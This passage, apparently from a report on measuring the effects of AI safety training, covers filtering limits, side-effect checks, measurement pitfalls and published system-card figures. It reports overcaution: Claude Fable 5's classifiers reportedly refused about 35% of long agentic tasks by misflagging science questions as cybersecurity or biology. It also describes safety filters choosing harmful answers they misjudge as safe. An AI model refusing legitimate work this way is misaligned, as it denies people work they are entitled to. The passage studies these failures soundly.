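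The method needs about ten prompts with a measurable risk, and after successful safety training there may be none. Importance sampling can help. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the risk for 30% of their reworded requests, and from those estimates accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. Such forecasts also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test contains.

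### Does filtering reach a floor?

If the remaining failure rate is too high, a developer can add a filter that generates several candidate answers and returns the one that looks safest. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested whether generating more candidates would eliminate harmful answers, using prompts about cybersecurity and other unsafe subjects. The table shows the share of harmful answers with the paper's simplest filter.

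| Model | 1 candidate | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that the harmful share falls and then levels off above zero. The smallest model's results fit this fairly well. For the largest model, the harmful share fell by about 29% with each fourfold increase from 1 to 16 candidates, and by 25% from 16 to 64. The decline slowed only slightly, so testing more candidates might have shown a much lower share.

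Dutt and colleagues also judged harm by keywords, such as exploit terminology and signs of step-by-step instructions. This method can flag a warning about an attack as harmful, in which case even a perfect filter would not reduce the measured harm to zero. It can also miss harmful answers that use euphemisms. The filter used keywords too when choosing among candidate answers, so part of the improvement may only reflect that it chose answers with fewer alarming words. They do not report how many prompts they used, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

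They also argue mathematically that the harmful share must stay above zero if training leaves every harmful response possible and the filter can query the model only a limited number of times. But that share can still become negligible. Suppose one candidate in ten is harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly. With 16 candidates, it would have to return a harmful answer only if all 16 were harmful, which has a probability of $10^{-16}$. If the filter could return a stock refusal in that case, it would never have to return a harmful answer.

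The problem is more serious when the filter fails to recognise harmful answers. As with best-of-$n$ sampling, generating more candidates then makes the filter more likely to return a harmful answer that it wrongly rates as the safest.

### Checks for side effects

A low rate of harmful answers doesn't show what else the training changed. Four further checks cover the main side effects.

| Check | How to do it | Sign of a problem |
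|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Write many versions of the penalised answer and compare their probabilities before and after training | Some versions have become more likely |
| Over-refusal | Ask harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones | The model refuses more of them |
| Diversity | Sample many answers to each ordinary prompt | The answers contain fewer distinct ideas |
| Other behaviour | Repeat tests of skills and habits that the training did not target | Results change in either direction |

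A developer can check for paraphrases without sampling, by directly calculating the probability that the model produces each one. This works even for an answer as rare as the one about firecrackers, but someone has to think of each paraphrase first.

Accuracy alone won't reveal a loss of diversity. In the mathematics experiments, training only with rewards reduced diversity, which showed up in Pass@256 but not in Pass@1.

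*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows why other behaviour should be tested too. Han trained a Qwen model to answer Korean questions in a few plain sentences instead of long lists, and the median answer length fell from more than 1,300 characters to 152. Nothing in this training concerned finance, but the model also gave fewer of the standard investment warnings, such as the risk of losing the original sum. The share it included without being asked fell from 27.6% to 6.1%.

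Most of this drop seems to have occurred because the retrained model wrote shorter answers. When Han told the original and retrained models to write answers of the same length, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percentage points for longer answers and was too small to detect for shorter ones. Han could not confirm afterwards that the right model had produced each set of answers in the finance tests, so these figures are less certain than the others.

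Han then used DPO to discourage stereotyped answers to questions that don't give enough information to answer, where the correct response is "unknown". This worked, but it also raised the share of unrelated answers containing stray text in other scripts from 4.9% to 20.7%. The increase came from fragments of Chinese.

The same experiment shows how a poorly chosen measure can hide success.

| Measure on 8,139 questions | Before safety training | After |
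|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 80.1% | 92.8% |
| Stereotyped answers, as a share of all questions | 17.2% | 6.7% |
| Stereotyped answers, as a share of questions answered | 86% | 93% |

Training replaced 827 of the model's 1,397 stereotyped answers with "unknown" and introduced only 18 new stereotyped answers. The last row makes the model look more biased because training removed an even larger proportion of the other answers, which raised the stereotyped share. Teaching a model to refuse can have the same effect, so harmful responses should be measured as a share of all prompts, including those the model refuses.

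Training can also change how well an automated detector works. Han used a strict and a loose detector for the investment warnings. The strict detector also flagged 44% of what the loose one flagged in the output of the model trained to be brief, but 99% for a model trained to give the warnings. A keyword test that worked well on the original model may therefore be unreliable on the retrained one.

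Small changes to a test can also change its result. Han had set a target of at least 93% "unknown" answers. When Han put the multiple-choice options in ten different orders, the same model met the target in two of them.

### Published safety results

Developers summarise their own checks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. To judge such claims, readers need to know how many prompts the developer used, how it chose them, and whether any separate safeguards were running.

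Those safeguards can make a large difference. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier version, Fable 5, refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. A test of the underlying model alone would have missed these refusals, which happened because the system flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model.

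Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to cut false alarms. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that the newer model's classifiers will still block some harmless uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

Even a precise figure applies only to the test that produced it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a safety rating of 90% based on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with a sampling error of only about 1.3 percentage points either way. Few ordinary conversations concern illicit behaviour, so the 10% of answers rated unsafe is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 gives unsafe answers in everyday use.
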